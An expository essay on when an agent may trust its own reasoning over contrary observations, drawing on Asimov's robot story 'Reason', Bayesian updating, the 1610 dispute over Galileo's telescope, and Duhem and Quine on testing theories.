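# May an agent reject observation in favour of its own reasoning?

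## What does it mean to reject an observation?

An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them. When an observation contradicts a conclusion it has already reached, it has to decide which of the two to doubt. Scientists usually trust observation over theory, with good reason, but observers get tired and instruments break, and an agent that believed every reading would soon hold many false beliefs. Philosophers of science, statisticians and engineers have all studied when an agent may trust its own reasoning instead. People use the phrase "rejecting an observation" for quite different acts, which need to be distinguished first.

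Isaac Asimov's short story "Reason" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, April 1941) contains several examples of an agent rejecting observation. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, work on a space station that beams energy to the planets. They oversee the robots that control the beam and the robots' coordinator, QT-1, an advanced model with an unusual ability to reason. QT-1 starts from the thought that it exists because it thinks, and concludes that the Earth, the stars and space itself do not exist. It believes that the station's power source is the "Master" and that humans are short-lived and unimportant. It holds that the senses are no match for "the clear light of rigid reason". When the engineers assemble a robot in front of it to prove that humans make robots, QT-1 replies that they only joined parts the Master had made. Then a storm arrives that could push the beam off target and burn populated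 areas. QT-1 keeps the beam perfectly on target, but believes that it merely kept the meters at their optimum, as the Master wished.

QT-1 accepts every meter reading and denies only that the dials have anything to do with a planet. It reads them at least as well as the engineers do and acts on them correctly.

### From a reading to a claim about the world

Diagnosing a fever with a thermometer involves a sensor reading, an observation report and a claim about the world. The sensor reading is the height of the mercury. More generally, it is the raw output from an eye, instrument or data feed, before anyone infers anything from it. An observation report states what someone observed, such as "The thermometer showed 39 degrees." It can be false even when the reading occurred, since the nurse may have misread the scale. The claim about the world is that the patient has a fever.

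The thermometer example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), which uses it to show how much the last step takes for granted. The step depends on the assumption that a thermometer like this one, used in this way under these conditions, indicates the patient's temperature. Philosophers call this an auxiliary assumption, meaning a further belief needed to derive a testable prediction from a theory. The nurse may never have thought about it, but if it is false, her use of the reading fails. This is one form of theory-ladenness, the dependence of observation, or of its description, on theories the observer already holds.

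The line between a report and a claim is partly a matter of choice. Looking at the same feverish child, one doctor may report red spots, another the symptoms of measles, and a third a case of measles. Each doctor asserts more than the one before and so has more room for error. Carl Hempel, one of the twentieth-century logical empiricists who tried to base science on neutral observation, wanted reports to stick to facts that any onlooker could check, such as a pointer coinciding with a mark on a dial. Observers can agree on such reports more easily, but inferring a fever from the pointer's position requires the assumptions that the report left out.

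An agent can deny that a reading occurred, or it can deny what others take the reading to show, and these denials call for different evidence. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his equipment also responded to the heavy tread of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside the laboratory. The resulting jumps in the record were real, but hearing the footsteps gave Katz excellent reason to deny that the nerve had caused them. To deny that the jumps had occurred, he would have had to find something wrong with the record.

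The philosopher John Pollock made the same distinction with a wall. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he describes a wall that looks grey to him but may be white, because the light is dim. Learning about the light does not change how the wall looks, but the look now gives less support to the belief that the wall is grey. Pollock called this kind of consideration an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is instead a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the painter saying that she painted the wall white. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath makes the general point that the ground for the belief remains but no longer justifies it.

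Undercutting an observation removes a reason for believing one thing without providing a reason for believing the opposite. An agent that discovers a fault in its instrument has less reason to believe the reading, but no new reason to believe the reading is false. In the same way, dim light is no evidence that the wall is white.

Single readings also differ from the regularities that theories describe. A theory of metals may have to explain why lead melts at about 327.5 °C, but it doesn't have to explain why one thermometer showed 329 °C one afternoon. The philosophers Jim Bogen and James Woodward distinguished these in 1988, calling the readings data and the regularities phenomena. On this distinction, a chemist who attributes one stray reading to measurement error has not yet defied any evidence against her theory. She would be defying it if the stray readings all deviated in the same direction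 and she kept discarding them.

### Refusing to look, disbelieving, explaining differently

*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) lists seven ways people respond to data that do not fit their theory: they ignore the data, reject them, exclude them as irrelevant to the theory, hold them in abeyance, reinterpret them, make a peripheral change to the theory, or give the theory up. The paper sorts these responses by whether the person accepts the data as valid, whether the person explains that decision, and whether the theory changes. Ignoring, rejecting and reinterpreting correspond closely to the three acts that matter most here.

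The simplest way to reject an observation is to refuse to look, as some professors reportedly did when offered Galileo's telescope. The agent never takes the reading, or ignores one that was taken, and doesn't explain why it would be wrong. Chinn and Brewer's historical example is the observation that hot water can freeze faster than cold. Aristotle, Descartes and Bacon all mentioned it, but after the development of thermodynamics it disappeared from the scientific literature until a Tanzanian high-school student rediscovered it. Refusing to look can be sensible, since no one has time to examine every report of a perpetual motion machine, but the justification has to be that looking takes effort and is unlikely to teach the agent anything.

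Disbelieving the report goes further, because the agent gives a reason for thinking that things did not happen as described. In one classroom study that Chinn and Brewer cite, a teacher dropped two blocks of different weight from about a metre, and they seemed to land together. Two pupils who believed that heavy things fall faster concluded that the blocks had still fallen at different rates, but that the difference was too small to see over such a short drop. Their physics was poor, but their form of objection was reasonable, because a coarse measurement cannot rule out a small effect. They could have asked to repeat the test from a greater height.

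Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported them from elements where Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, switched the apparatus between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. This showed that their reports did not depend on the particles, so Chadwick could reject them without arguing from Rutherford's results that the flashes were impossible.

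Disbelieving an observation without a reason amounts to ignoring it. On 16 April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with oil droplets, recorded one drop in a session that he thought had gone well, and wrote "Publish" beside the data. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He published neither the result nor his grounds for leaving it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the episode as a warning that a scientist who drops a value needs some explanation beyond its disagreement with what he expected. Millikan may have been right about the drop, but readers of his paper could not have checked.

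An agent that accepts a report but explains it differently is not rejecting the observation. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test in which one adds a gas to a sample standing over water and notes how far the water level changes. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, which he believed burning bodies release. Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen, but the two reported the same water levels throughout. Similarly, when Alvarez proposed that a meteor had caused the extinctions at the end of the Cretaceous, his main evidence was a layer of clay unusually rich in iridium. Some scientists accepted that the clay was rich in iridium but thought the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above.

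QT-1 reinterprets what it observes, both the meter readings and the robot that the engineers built. Reinterpretation is the hardest of the three to overturn because repeating the observation doesn't help. Watching the water a hundred more times would not have given Priestley a reason to change his explanation. Only an observation that the two explanations predict differently can help.

An agent can also put off choosing between an observation and its own reasoning. André-Marie Ampère obtained an experimental result that his theory of electrodynamics could not explain. He accepted the result as valid but kept the theory, and more than two years later he found a modification that reconciled the two.

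### What "its own reasoning" may be

The agent's own reasoning varies just as much. At its strongest, it is a proof. Someone who counts 55 chairs in seven rows of eight should count again, because seven times eight is 56. But only the multiplication is certain. Somebody had to check that each row holds eight chairs, and may have made a mistake. QT-1 believes its own argument is a proof of this kind, but Powell tells Donovan that cold logic can prove anything "if you pick the proper postulates".

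The next strongest kind of reasoning is a well-tested theory, such as the chemistry that leads a student to suspect her thermometer or the purity of her sample when lead seems to melt at 350 °C. A forecast from past data is weaker still. A water engineer who has seen a reservoir fall two centimetres a day for a month will doubt a gauge that shows it a metre higher overnight, although a cloudburst upstream could have raised the water that much. Sometimes the reasoning is little more than a guess about how things ought to be. Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes of falling drops from 1875, drew them as symmetrical stars. When he photographed splashes in 1894, he found irregular splats. He then went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some irregular splashes at the time but dismissed them as accidents.

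Apart from pure mathematics and pure guesswork, nearly all of an agent's reasoning rests on earlier observation. Suppose a student's thermometer reading disagrees with the accepted melting point of lead. She trusts the accepted value because many chemists before her measured it, so when she doubts her reading, she is trusting thousands of earlier readings over one new one. Describing this as a conflict between reason and the senses hides the role of those earlier observations. Chinn and Brewer call a belief entrenched when it has a great deal of evidence behind it and helps explain things in many areas, and they expected entrenched beliefs to resist anomalous data the most. Some of that resistance is stubbornness, and some is fair regard for the older evidence.

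An agent that always accepted the newest reading would throw that evidence away. Chinn and Brewer noted that most AI programs for scientific discovery in their day did this, assuming that any conflicting data were correct and that the theory had to change.

### Weighing old evidence against new

Probability theory gives a way to set the two against each other. The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before the agent takes the new evidence into account, and the posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule that connects them, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning, in an example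 from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7 in 12 chance. Then:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The strength of a piece of evidence depends only on the ratio of its probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* compares two medical tests. One comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and the other for 60% and 20%. A positive result on either test is equally strong evidence of sickness, because it is three times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If one patient in five is sick, the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4, and a positive result raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

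Suppose an inspector scans the welds of a bridge. She knows from long records that one weld in a hundred is cracked, so the prior odds of a crack are 1 to 99. Her scanner flags 90% of cracked welds and 9% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. When it flags a weld, the posterior odds of a crack are 1/99 × 10, or 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 99), about 9%. Counting welds gives the same answer. Of 10,000 welds, 100 are cracked and the scanner flags 90 of them; 9,900 are sound and it flags 891. So 90 of the 981 flagged welds, about 9%, are cracked.

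She is therefore right to think that the report is probably false, even though the scanner is fairly good. Effective Altruism Concepts' *bayes rule* uses cancer tests to show that even relatively strong evidence need not make the posterior high when the prior is low. Mortality figures give another example. About 0.87% of Americans died in 2000, so the odds that a randomly chosen person died were roughly 1 to 114. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that learning the person was 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10, which raises the probability of death to 8.2%.

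Even if the inspector disbelieves the scanner's report, she should still keep it as evidence. It has raised the chance of a crack from 1% to 9%, which on a bridge is ample reason to climb up and look. It also affects what she should conclude from later scans. If a second scan, whose errors are independent of the first's, also reports a crack, the odds become 100 to 99 and a crack is slightly more probable than not. If she had discarded the first report as an obvious error, the second would have brought the chance only to 9% again, and she could have gone on dismissing one report after another.

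The three kinds of rejection differ in these terms. An agent that refuses to look keeps its prior because it has received no evidence. An agent that disbelieves a report may have done the same calculation as the inspector. An agent that explains the report differently claims that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because the report was about as probable on its own view as on the rival one. QT-1 can make that claim for every meter on the station, and if it is correct, no meter reading will change its view. But a likelihood is the probability that a view assigned to the evidence beforehand, and QT-1 fits the Master's wishes to each reading after it arrives. The engineers expected a storm that would threaten the beam, but QT-1's religion gave it no reason to expect one.

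## Were the people who doubted Galileo's telescope unreasonable?

In January 1610 Galileo Galilei, professor of mathematics at Padua, pointed a telescope he had built at Jupiter. He saw small stars beside it that changed places from night to night, and concluded that they were four moons circling the planet. In March he published the discovery in *The Starry Messenger*, along with mountains on the Moon and a great many previously unseen stars. The mountains and Jupiter's moons contradicted the cosmology taught in the universities, which was derived from Aristotle and held that the heavenly bodies are perfect spheres that all circle the Earth. Jupiter's moons also helped Copernicus's case, made in 1543, that the Earth travels round the Sun, because they showed that a planet could move without losing its moons.

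Many scholars did not believe Galileo. History Today's *Galileo's Telescopes* distinguishes people who refused his offer to look from people who looked and could not see what he described. The letters of 1610 and 1611 contain much more about the second group, although in the popular story the scholars refused to look because they thought they already knew from Aristotle what was there.

### Cremonini and Libri

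The charge that philosophers refused to look through the telescope comes from Galileo. On 19 August 1610 he wrote to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that the leading philosophers of Padua had never been willing to see the planets, the Moon or the telescope, though he had offered a thousand times to show them. He complained, without naming anyone, that such men looked for truth by comparing texts.

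Cesare Cremonini, Padua's professor of natural philosophy and a friend of Galileo's, is the doubter people usually have in mind. The best evidence about him is a letter to Galileo of 29 July 1611 from Paolo Gualdo, who knew both men. Gualdo had teased Cremonini that Galileo was waiting nervously for Cremonini's new book on the heavens. Cremonini answered that Galileo had no need to worry, since the book did not mention Galileo's observations. He said he did not want to approve things that he knew nothing about and had not seen. When Gualdo said that this was exactly what upset Galileo, Cremonini replied that he thought nobody but Galileo had seen them. He then added, "All this staring through those lenses just befuddles my brain" (translation from Museo Galileo's *Cesare Cremonini*).

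The Museo Galileo counts Cremonini among the Aristotelians who obstinately refused to look. But he complained that the lenses dazed him, so he had presumably tried them. Linda Hall Library's *Cesare Cremonini* (2024) mentions the view that he had looked, seen nothing, and so declined an offer to look again. The historian William Ashworth, who wrote it, doubts that Cremonini refused because he thought Aristotle could not be wrong. In Gualdo's letter, Gualdo himself jokes that Cremonini has sworn by the words of the Master. Cremonini says only that Galileo should have kept out of such whirligigs and stayed in Padua, where he was free.

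Cremonini's position was still poor. By July 1611 people in several cities had seen the moons, so he was wrong to think that only Galileo had, and he could have learned this by asking. He was also about to publish a book on the heavens, and another look would have taken very little effort.

There is less evidence about Giulio Libri, a philosopher at Pisa. Galileo told Kepler that Pisa's leading philosopher, presumably Libri, had argued before the Grand Duke of Tuscany as if logic were a magic spell that could pull the new planets out of the sky. When Libri died that December, Galileo wrote that Libri had never wanted to see these things on Earth but might see them on his way to heaven. Both reports come from Galileo, whom Libri was attacking, and neither gives Libri's reasons.

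### The two nights in Bologna

Giovanni Antonio Magini, professor of mathematics at Bologna, doubted the existence of Jupiter's moons before he had tried Galileo's telescope. He had once watched a solar eclipse through coloured glasses he had made and seen three suns, and he suspected that Galileo's lenses had produced a similar illusion. He planned to get a telescope and check.

On 24 and 25 April 1610 Galileo brought his telescope to Magini's house. Magini told Kepler that none of the more than twenty learned men there saw the new planets perfectly. His assistant, Martin Horky, wrote to Kepler that he had not slept on either night and had tested the instrument in countless ways. He said it worked wonders on Earth but gave false images of the heavens, because it showed fixed stars double. Near a small star in the tail of the Great Bear he had seen four tiny companions, just like the ones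 Galileo reported beside Jupiter. In May he added that the bright star Spica had appeared double, and that he could make a single light at night appear as four.

Horky's objection was a good one, although he was hardly impartial. In his letter he mocks Galileo's thinning hair and accuses him of having syphilis, and he had secretly taken a wax impression of the telescope. In June Magini threw him out of the house because Horky had gone against his orders and had an attack on Galileo printed. But a telescope that shows a single star as two may also show false companions beside Jupiter, and Horky was right to check this by pointing it at other stars. The light was an even better test, because he could walk up to it and count how many lights were really there.

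Some of what he saw in the Great Bear may have been real. The small star he described, now called Alcor, is next to Mizar, which a telescope can separate into two stars. This cannot explain what he saw when he looked at Spica.

Horky had also, without noticing, collected evidence in Galileo's favour. When Kepler read Horky's attack, he found that Horky admitted seeing two planets near Jupiter on 24 April and four on 25 April. Kepler checked a chart that Galileo had sent to the Tuscan ambassador in Prague, and it showed the same numbers on those dates. This match made it very unlikely that Galileo had invented his observations. It was weaker evidence that the moons existed, because both men had used the same telescope and a single fault in it could have misled them both. Even so, a flaw in the glass should have produced the same false stars on both nights, whereas both men recorded twice as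 many on the second.

### Sizzi's seven planets

Francesco Sizzi, a Florentine, argued that Jupiter's moons could not exist, whatever anyone saw. In *Dianoia Astronomica* (1611) he held that there must be exactly seven planets, counting the Sun and the Moon, as astronomers then did. He reasoned that just as the head has two eyes, two ears, two nostrils and a mouth, the heavens have two favourable planets, two unfavourable ones, two great lights, and Mercury, which is neutral. He also cited other sevens in nature, such as the seven metals. In the usual English retelling, he further argued that the moons are invisible to the naked eye and so cannot influence the Earth, that they would therefore be useless, and that they therefore do not exist.

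Some readers took seriously Sizzi's argument that there were only seven planets. A friar in Perugia wrote in July 1611 that Sizzi's reasons were very probable. But people had arrived at the number seven by counting the planets visible to the naked eye, so it could not rule out others.

The step from "useless" to "nonexistent" was no better, as Kepler's reply to Galileo in April 1610 shows. Like Sizzi, Kepler believed that God makes nothing without a use, but he accepted the moons. Since they were no use to people on Earth, he concluded that Jupiter very probably has inhabitants to enjoy them. The premise Sizzi used to rule out the moons was equally compatible with their existence. Kepler also had a favourite theory at stake, that the five regular solids fix the spaces between the planets. He checked whether the moons contradicted it and decided that their orbits were too narrow to matter.

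### Better reasons for doubt

In 1610 no published theory explained why two lenses in a tube should show distant things accurately. Galileo promised one in *The Starry Messenger*, but the historian Biagioli notes in *Replication or Monopoly?* that it never appeared and that no manuscript of it is known. Kepler published a theory of lenses in 1611, after the main dispute was over.

The instruments were also hard to use. Galileo's telescope showed only about a quarter of the Moon at a time, dimmed the view and shook unless something held it steady, according to *The Spyglass and the Astronomer*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a history of the telescope by Bucciantini, Camerota and Giudice. Galileo warned the astronomer Christopher Clavius that the observer's pulse and breathing were enough to spoil an observation. Kepler saw clearly at first, but rainbow colours appeared if he kept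 looking. He also noticed that glasses that suited him did not suit other people.

Most telescopes were too weak to show the moons. Galileo had written that an observer needed a magnification of about twenty. Kepler told him that the only telescope in Prague that magnified twenty times was blurred and dim, and that the best of the others magnified ten times. The friar in Perugia complained that his town had many telescopes and that none of them showed these marvels. That was poor evidence against Galileo, because a weak telescope would fail to show the moons whether or not they existed. But the people of Perugia still had only reports to rely on.

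Several people responded sensibly. The Elector of Cologne's mathematician said he would neither approve nor disapprove until he had tried Galileo's instrument. In Venice, Giovanni Camillo Gloriosi looked through a telescope once or twice, saw two small stars very close to Jupiter, and would not say whether they were fixed or moving. He thought the question needed a better instrument and many more nights. Even Kepler, who had endorsed the discovery in print, told Galileo in an August letter that its authority rested on him alone, and asked for other witnesses.

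Not all the doubters shared Aristotle's picture of the heavens. Michael Maestlin, who had taught Kepler the Copernican system at Tübingen, welcomed Horky's attack. He had worried that nobody could refute Galileo's claims about the moons, since Galileo could tell any critic that their telescope was not as good as his. Maestlin compared this to a man so sure of his clock that he would sooner believe the Sun was wrong. He was relieved because he thought Horky had found the error in Galileo's own instrument. Horky was wrong about the moons, but Maestlin was right that a claim deserves suspicion if only its author can check it.

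### Did Galileo make checking difficult?

Biagioli argues that Galileo deliberately kept his telescopes from other astronomers. After publishing *Sidereus Nuncius*, Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who could help his career and would not compete with him, but sent none to astronomers. When Kepler asked for one, Galileo replied that his best telescope was going into the Grand Duke's collection and that he had taken his grinding machine apart for his move to Florence. Magini asked for an eyepiece and did not get it. When Clavius had trouble seeing Jupiter's moons, Galileo advised him to use a sturdy mount.

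The book was just as unhelpful to anyone who wanted to build a telescope. It did not explain how to grind the lenses or give their size and focal length, and it left out the ring of card or metal that Galileo used to cover the irregular edge of the front lens. He mentioned this ring in a letter to a courtier in January 1610, but Clavius learned what it was for only after he had confirmed the moons.

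According to Biagioli, Galileo thought his observations were easy to repeat and feared that anyone who repeated them would make the next discovery before him. Galileo himself wrote that he had rushed the book through the press in case somebody else published first. His fear was realistic, since Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no training in optics, built a telescope and saw the moons within about two months of the book's publication.

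But good telescopes really were scarce. Kepler never managed to build one as powerful as Galileo's, and Galileo admitted that only a handful of his own showed everything he had reported, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. Biagioli's evidence explains why Galileo didn't share those few, but his motive made little difference to the doubters. In the summer of 1610, an astronomer usually could not make the observation that would have changed his mind, and Galileo was partly to blame.

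### Feyerabend's defence of the doubters

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that the early telescopic evidence was too weak to win the debate by itself, so Galileo had to rely on persuasion, which Feyerabend called propaganda.

Feyerabend argued that a telescope's success on Earth did not show that it could be trusted in the sky. Someone who looks at a distant church already knows what churches look like and can correct a distorted image, but nobody had ever seen a moon of Jupiter close up. Most philosophers of the time also believed that the heavens were made of a different substance from the Earth, and Galileo's printed pictures of the Moon did not match the real Moon well. He also thought that Galileo used the telescope to defend the Copernican theory and then used the theory to defend the telescope, when both were doubtful. If Copernicus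 was right, Mars and Venus should look far larger when they are near the Earth than when they are distant. They do through a telescope, but not to the naked eye.

Galileo could answer this last point without the telescope. In *The Starry Messenger* he noted that bright stars look very small when they first appear at twilight, and that Venus in daylight looks no bigger than one of the faintest stars. Since Venus does not shrink at dawn, the eye must be adding glare to small bright lights at night. Anyone could check these observations, and they gave a reason to distrust the naked eye about the sizes of planets in particular.

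Biagioli objects that views like Feyerabend's cannot explain how quickly the dispute ended. Astronomers commonly accepted Galileo's claims within nine months, even though Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe for about two of them. They are unlikely to have changed their whole view of nature that quickly, and many of them remained opposed to Copernicus. Feyerabend's account fits April 1610 well, and it fits observations of the Moon better than those of Jupiter's moons. Observers had to interpret patches of light and dark on the Moon, but for Jupiter's moons they only had to record where a few points of light stood each night.

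### How the dispute was settled

People had been testing spyglasses on steeples and ships since 1608. In April 1611 guests at a banquet on a hill in Rome used Galileo's telescope to read an inscription on the Lateran, about two miles away. Tests like these showed that the instrument magnified distant objects faithfully, since anyone could walk over and compare. They did not address Horky's complaint, which was about bright points on a dark background.

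The motions of the moons were a much better answer to him. A fault in a lens should affect every bright star and should not produce regular motion. The four points stayed close to Jupiter and moved back and forth beside it at regular intervals. By May 1610 Galileo had worked out that the slowest moon took about fifteen days to orbit Jupiter. In the spring of 1611 Kepler, using a mediocre telescope, found a period of about eight days for the next slowest, close to the true value of just over seven. In 1612 Galileo published periods for all four, giving the slowest 16 days and 18 hours, about an hour and a half longer than the modern figure.

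Kepler first saw Jupiter's moons at the end of August 1610, through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. He had each observer draw what he saw in chalk, out of sight of the others, so that they could not influence one another. He then compared the drawings. But they all used the same telescope, which Galileo had made, so a fault in it could still have misled them all.

The Jesuit astronomers of the Collegio Romano in Rome confirmed Galileo's observations with telescopes that did not come from him. Their leader, Clavius, was in his seventies and the most respected astronomer in Catholic Europe. In October 1610 the painter Cigoli reported Clavius's joke that one would first have to build a telescope that made the four stars and then showed them. Using telescopes that Santini had sent or that the Jesuit Paolo Lembo had built, the astronomers saw the points of light near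 Jupiter on 22 November and on several later nights. Clavius still wrote that he was not sure they were planets. On 17 December he told Galileo that they were, because they changed position relative to Jupiter and to one another. Biagioli treats that date as a cautious estimate of when the dispute ended.

When Galileo announced that Saturn consisted of three bodies, Clavius replied that it only looked oblong in the Jesuits' telescopes. The three bodies were really the planet and its ring, which neither man recognised. Clavius accepted that the Moon looked uneven, but he wrongly thought this was more likely due to differences in density than to mountains. Even so, his agreement about Jupiter counted for more because he was willing to disagree about other things.

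Most of the serious doubters changed their minds when the evidence changed. By August 1611, according to a visitor from Bologna, Magini owned a telescope, spent his time looking at the Moon and stars, and laughed at people who said the new stars were not there. Withholding belief had been reasonable in the spring of 1610, but anyone who still did so by the summer of 1611 had to explain how lenses ground by different people could all show the same four points moving in the same way.

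### The discs that were not there

The telescope misled some of the people who trusted it. It made bright stars look like tiny round discs, much like the planets, and Galileo and most other observers took the discs to be the actual bodies of the stars. This mistake created a serious problem for Copernicus's theory.

If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly during the year as the observer's position changes. This shift is called parallax, and nobody could find it. Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away for it to show. But an object that is very far away and still looks like a disc must be very large. The star's size follows from two angles, the apparent width of its disc and its parallax, which is the angle that the distance from the Earth to the Sun would cover if seen from the star:

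**star's diameter ÷ Earth–Sun distance = width of disc ÷ parallax**

The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured these discs for his *Almagestum Novum* (1651) and gave Sirius a width of about 18 arcseconds, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. Suppose astronomers would have noticed a parallax of 10 arcseconds and found none. Then, if the Earth moves, Sirius must be at least 1.8 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or more than 190 Suns side by side. If the Earth stands still, the missing parallax needs no explanation. The stars can lie just beyond Saturn, and their discs then imply ordinary sizes.

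In *Setting Aside All Authority* (2015), the historian Christopher Graney argues that this was one of the strongest scientific objections to Copernicus, and that Riccioli was right to press it. Some Copernicans could only reply that an all-powerful God could make stars as big as he liked.

Galileo had similar evidence in his own notes. In 1617 he measured the two stars of Mizar as discs about 6 and 4 arcseconds wide, 15 arcseconds apart. The Sun's disc is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. If both stars are as large as the Sun, one is 300 times as far away as the Sun and the other 450 times. At those distances, the Earth's motion would make the two stars shift past each other by several arcminutes over a year, many times the gap between them, but no such shift occurs. Galileo did not publish the measurements, and he went on believing that the Earth moves.

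Galileo was right that the Earth moves, but the discs he saw when he looked at stars through his telescope were false. Light spreads slightly when it passes through any opening, so a telescope turns even a perfect point into a small disc. The disc's angular radius is about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the opening. For a lens 2.5 centimetres wide, the radius is about 5.5 arcseconds, while the true width of Sirius is about 0.006 arcseconds. George Airy worked out this theory in 1835.

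An observer could have found good reason to doubt the discs much earlier. The Moon moves across the sky by about half an arcsecond every second, so it should take about ten seconds to cover a disc 5 arcseconds wide. In 1637 the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and saw the stars vanish instantly. His remarks came out only in 1662, eleven years after Riccioli's book. Before then, a Copernican who dismissed the discs would have been correct, but with little to support the dismissal except the theory that the discs seemed to refute.

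### Galileo's praise of Copernicus

In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo praised two astronomers for setting argument above observation, though he mocked the philosophers for doing the same. Salviati, the character who speaks for him, says that he cannot admire enough how Copernicus, and the ancient Greek Aristarchus before him, could "make reason so conquer sense". They had overruled observations of Mars and Venus. Salviati explains that, on the Copernican theory, Mars should look about sixty times as large at its nearest as at its farthest, but to the naked eye it looks only four or five times as large. Venus should sometimes appear as a crescent, but nobody had ever seen one.

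Copernicus's theory had a great deal of other evidence behind it, since it accounted for centuries of recorded planetary positions. Sizzi's sevens explained none of these. There was also a plausible reason why the naked eye might fail in this case. In a letter of December 1610, Galileo's former pupil Benedetto Castelli reasoned that if Copernicus was right, Venus must sometimes be horned, and that its small size and glare could have hidden the horns. When he asked Galileo whether the telescope showed them, Galileo had already seen Venus change shape.

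In the *Dialogue*, another character, Sagredo, says that Copernicus would have been delighted to see this confirmed. Salviati agrees, but says that scholars would then have admired his intellect much less.

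## Does logic ever force a thinker to give up a theory that an observation contradicts?

Copernicus broke no rule of logic when he kept his theory despite how Mars and Venus looked to the naked eye. The theory implied nothing about how large Mars would look without the added assumption that the naked eye judges the size of small bright lights correctly, and a Copernican could doubt that assumption instead. The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) argued that every test of a physical theory leaves a choice of this kind. According to Brenner's *Holism a century ago* (1990), Duhem first published the argument in 1894, and his *Physical Theory and Experiment* works it out with examples from optics.

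### Duhem's argument

Suppose that a theory T and a set of auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and that O does not occur. Then:

**(T and A) implies O. Not O. Therefore T and A are not both true.**

The conclusion leaves open whether T, A, or both are false. Since A is usually a long list, the mistake may be in any of a dozen places.

Duhem's main example concerns polarised light, whose vibrations all lie in one direction. F. E. Neumann held that they run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation, which many others doubted. Otto Wiener predicted that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment with a photographic plate, found no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

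To predict the bands from Neumann's idea, Wiener had also assumed that light consists of regular vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's brightness, and that a photographic plate reacts more strongly to brighter light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's idea by giving up the second assumption and measuring brightness by potential energy instead. So the missing bands refuted Neumann's idea only for someone who was more confident in the other assumptions than in that idea.

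Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to guess the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

The premise "not O" is also open to doubt, because it depends on someone's report of what happened. An agent whose prediction fails can therefore blame the theory, an auxiliary assumption or the observation report. Logic rules out only the option of keeping all three. It would force the agent to give up the theory if the other two were beyond doubt, but in practice they never quite are.

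### Quine's stronger claim

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that a person can save any belief from a conflicting experience, even a belief of mathematics or logic, by adjusting something else. This went further than Duhem, who was writing about physics. Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem never held that a scientist could save every hypothesis this way. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, the person must change something, but has a great deal of choice about what.

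One of Quine's examples is the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who walked down the street and saw only wooden houses would normally give it up. But she could keep it "by pleading hallucination", or even by changing the laws of logic so that the belief and the experience no longer conflict. Quine concluded that people can keep any statement "come what may" by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. He also concluded that no statement is safe from revision, since physicists had considered giving up a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

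Logic allows a thinker to keep a theory by dismissing a contrary observation as a hallucination, as Quine claims. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan (1990) replies that this proves very little, because people obviously can cling to a belief against all the evidence. He argues that Quine's claim would matter to science only if doing so were always reasonable, and he finds no argument for that in Quine's paper.

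Laudan distinguishes two ways of reconciling a theory with an observation that contradicts it. One is to drop the auxiliary assumption that led to the failed prediction and put nothing in its place. This always removes the contradiction, but the theory also loses whatever else the assumption helped it explain, and the support those explanations gave it. A follower of Neumann who stopped assuming anything about brightness and energy could no longer explain why photographic plates react as they do. The other way is to find a new assumption that leads to the observation, as Poincaré did. Nobody has proved that a suitable one always exists. Even when it does, a rival theory may have better support. Laudan points out that if consistency with the evidence were enough, the flat-Earth hypothesis would be as sound as the round-Earth one.

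If the walker on Elm Street claims that her eyes deceived her there, she has to explain why she trusts them on the next street, and why her neighbours saw the same thing and her camera recorded it. She can make a further excuse for each, but every excuse requires her to give up another belief that she had good reason to hold.

Laudan is a little hard on Quine, who did not recommend dismissing contrary observations as hallucinations. Quine wrote that people naturally change their beliefs as little as possible and that they also favour simplicity. Laudan notes that Quine's later book *Word and Object* makes the milder claim that the evidence will probably always fit more than one theory equally well. That claim does not imply that it is reasonable to keep any theory one likes.

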